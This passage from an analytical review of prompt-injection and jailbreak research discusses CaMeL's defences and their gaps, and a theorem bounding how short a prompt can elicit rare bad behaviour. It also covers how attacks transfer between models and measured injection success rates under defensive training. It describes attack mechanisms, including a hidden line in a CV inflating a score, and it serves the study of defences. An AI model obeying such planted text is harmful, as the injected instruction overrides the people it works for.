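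*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the injections in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) compares CaMeL with three simpler defences and calls its loss of usefulness comparatively modest and its gain in security substantial. However, someone has to write CaMeL's policies, and tasks whose next step depends on what a document says don't fit easily into a plan made in advance. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that plans written in a restricted form of Python are hard to analyse before they run, which weakens the guarantees. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* also discusses the further problem of injections that pass from one agent to another.

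CaMeL's success supports the single-stream account at the level of the whole system. When untrusted text can no longer reach the part that chooses actions, most injections fail, even though the models haven't changed. This separation should also make transfer less useful to an attacker, because a text that works against every model still can't change the plan.

The second model may be as easy to fool as before. If it is used to score a CV, a hidden line in the CV could still raise the score, because a high score is a permitted value from the expected source. CaMeL also treats the user's instructions as trusted, so it does not protect against jailbreaks.

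### Behaviour that remains possible

The fourth account is a theorem. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked whether training that makes a behaviour rare, but not impossible, can ever be safe against prompts. They describe a model's distribution over text as a mixture of an ill-behaved part and a well-behaved part:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

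The weight $\alpha$ is small after safety training but greater than zero. A score $B$ rates how well or badly each sentence behaves, from $-1$ to $+1$. The theorem makes two further assumptions. After any prompt, the ill-behaved part has an average score of at most some negative number $\gamma$. The two parts also stay distinguishable, so that each new sentence written by $P_-$ favours $P_-$ over $P_+$ by more than $\beta$ on average, measured on a logarithmic scale. Then for any small $\varepsilon$ there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \varepsilon$, with a length in sentences of

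$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

The proof treats the prompt as evidence. Because the model predicts what comes next from what it has read, text typical of the ill-behaved part shifts weight towards that part. If $\alpha$ is $e^{-20}$, or about two in a billion, and $\beta$ is 10, each sentence of such text multiplies the odds of the ill-behaved part by about 22,000. After two sentences the odds are about even, and after three the ill-behaved part dominates. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer would add less than one sentence to the prompt.

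Other precautions also only lengthen the prompt an attacker needs. If a system generates $n$ answers and returns the best-behaved one, the attacker needs $\log n / \beta$ more sentences. If a fixed system message encourages good behaviour, the length of the attacker's prompt grows roughly in proportion to the length of that message.

It is uncertain whether real models meet the theorem's assumptions. Every language model gives some tiny probability to almost any text, but the theorem also requires a distinct part of the model that behaves badly after every prompt. Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract such a part from a model, so they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B to behave badly and used it as a stand-in. Prompts written by the copy made the original model behave badly too after about three sentences, close to the prediction. The experiment tested attitudes, such as disagreeableness and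 hostility to immigration, so it doesn't show that similar prompts would make a model give instructions for a weapon.

They also found that $\beta$ was about five times as large in the safety-trained model as in the pre-trained one. From this they conjecture that safety training might make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

The theorem says nothing about universal or transferable attacks. It states that for every model and every behaviour that meet the assumptions, a prompt exists. It doesn't state that one prompt exists for all of them. The prompt in the proof consists of text from one model's own ill-behaved part, for one behaviour, and another model will have a different one. If an attacker samples a prompt from model X and uses it on model Y, each sentence changes the log-odds of Y's ill-behaved part by an average of

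$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_-^X \Vert P_+^Y) - D_{\text{KL}}(P_-^X \Vert P_-^Y)$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much one distribution differs from another. The prompt works on Y only if X's bad text looks more like Y's bad text than like Y's good text. Models trained on similar data might meet this condition, but that is an extra assumption.

Defences can't easily refute the theorem, because failing to find a working prompt doesn't prove that none exists. The theorem also applies only to the model, not to the prompt-length limits or filters that a product can add around it.

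### Is "architecture" the right word?

People who say that models share an architectural weakness may mean any of four things. The table lists an experiment that would isolate each one, and the closest existing evidence.

| What models share | Experiment that would isolate it | Closest evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The transformer design | Train a network of another design on the same data with the same recipe | Image attacks on older designs |
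| A single channel for text | Mark trusted and untrusted tokens inside the network, and change nothing else | StruQ, which also changed the training |
| The training recipe | Fine-tune the same starting model in different ways | Meta-SecAlign: 99.7% down to 4.0% on SEP |
| The training data | Keep the model and recipe, and change the examples | Meta-SecAlign with different answers: 4.0% or 36.2% on SEP |

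Universal or transferable attacks do not, in general, require a transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading language models, whose central part is attention. The image classifiers that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked in 2016 were convolutional networks, which process small patches of a picture and have no attention layers. Some patterns still worked on most pictures and on several networks. The design also doesn't determine how often an injection succeeds. Chen and colleagues tested four models from two developers, with 4 to 109 billion parameters. Before defensive training, the models obeyed between 96.2% and 99.7% of the instructions planted in SEP. Afterwards, the same networks obeyed between 4.0% and 6.4%.

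The role of the single channel is harder to assess because none of these studies changed it alone. StruQ introduced separators together with new training examples and a filter. Wallace and colleagues suggested a cleaner variant for future work, in which the network would represent tokens differently depending on their level of trust. If such a model resisted adapted attacks much better than one with the same training and ordinary tokens, the channel would be an important cause. GCG's 47.1% success rate against Meta-SecAlign leaves that possibility open, but better training might also lower that rate.

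The effects of training recipes and training data are hard to separate because developers usually change both. One comparison in the Meta-SecAlign study separates them fairly well. Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B three times with the same recipe and the same planted instructions, changing only the source of the example answers. Attacks on SEP succeeded 4.0% of the time when the answers came from the model itself, 36.2% when they came from GPT-5, and 3.4% when they came from a much older OpenAI model. However, the agent trained on the older model's answers completed only 15.5% of its jobs. Changing the data alone can therefore greatly alter both security and usefulness.

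These experiments measure how vulnerable each model is, but what makes a model vulnerable doesn't necessarily make attacks transfer. To study transfer, researchers could train four models from independent starting points, one for each combination of two training recipes and two datasets, and test attacks made on each model against the other three. If attacks transferred mainly between models with the same recipe, or mainly between models with the same data, that shared factor would be the better explanation. Attacks that worked equally well on all four would suggest a more general cause, such as the single channel or the design of the network. Similar internal representations could produce any of these patterns, so researchers would also need to measure the representations.
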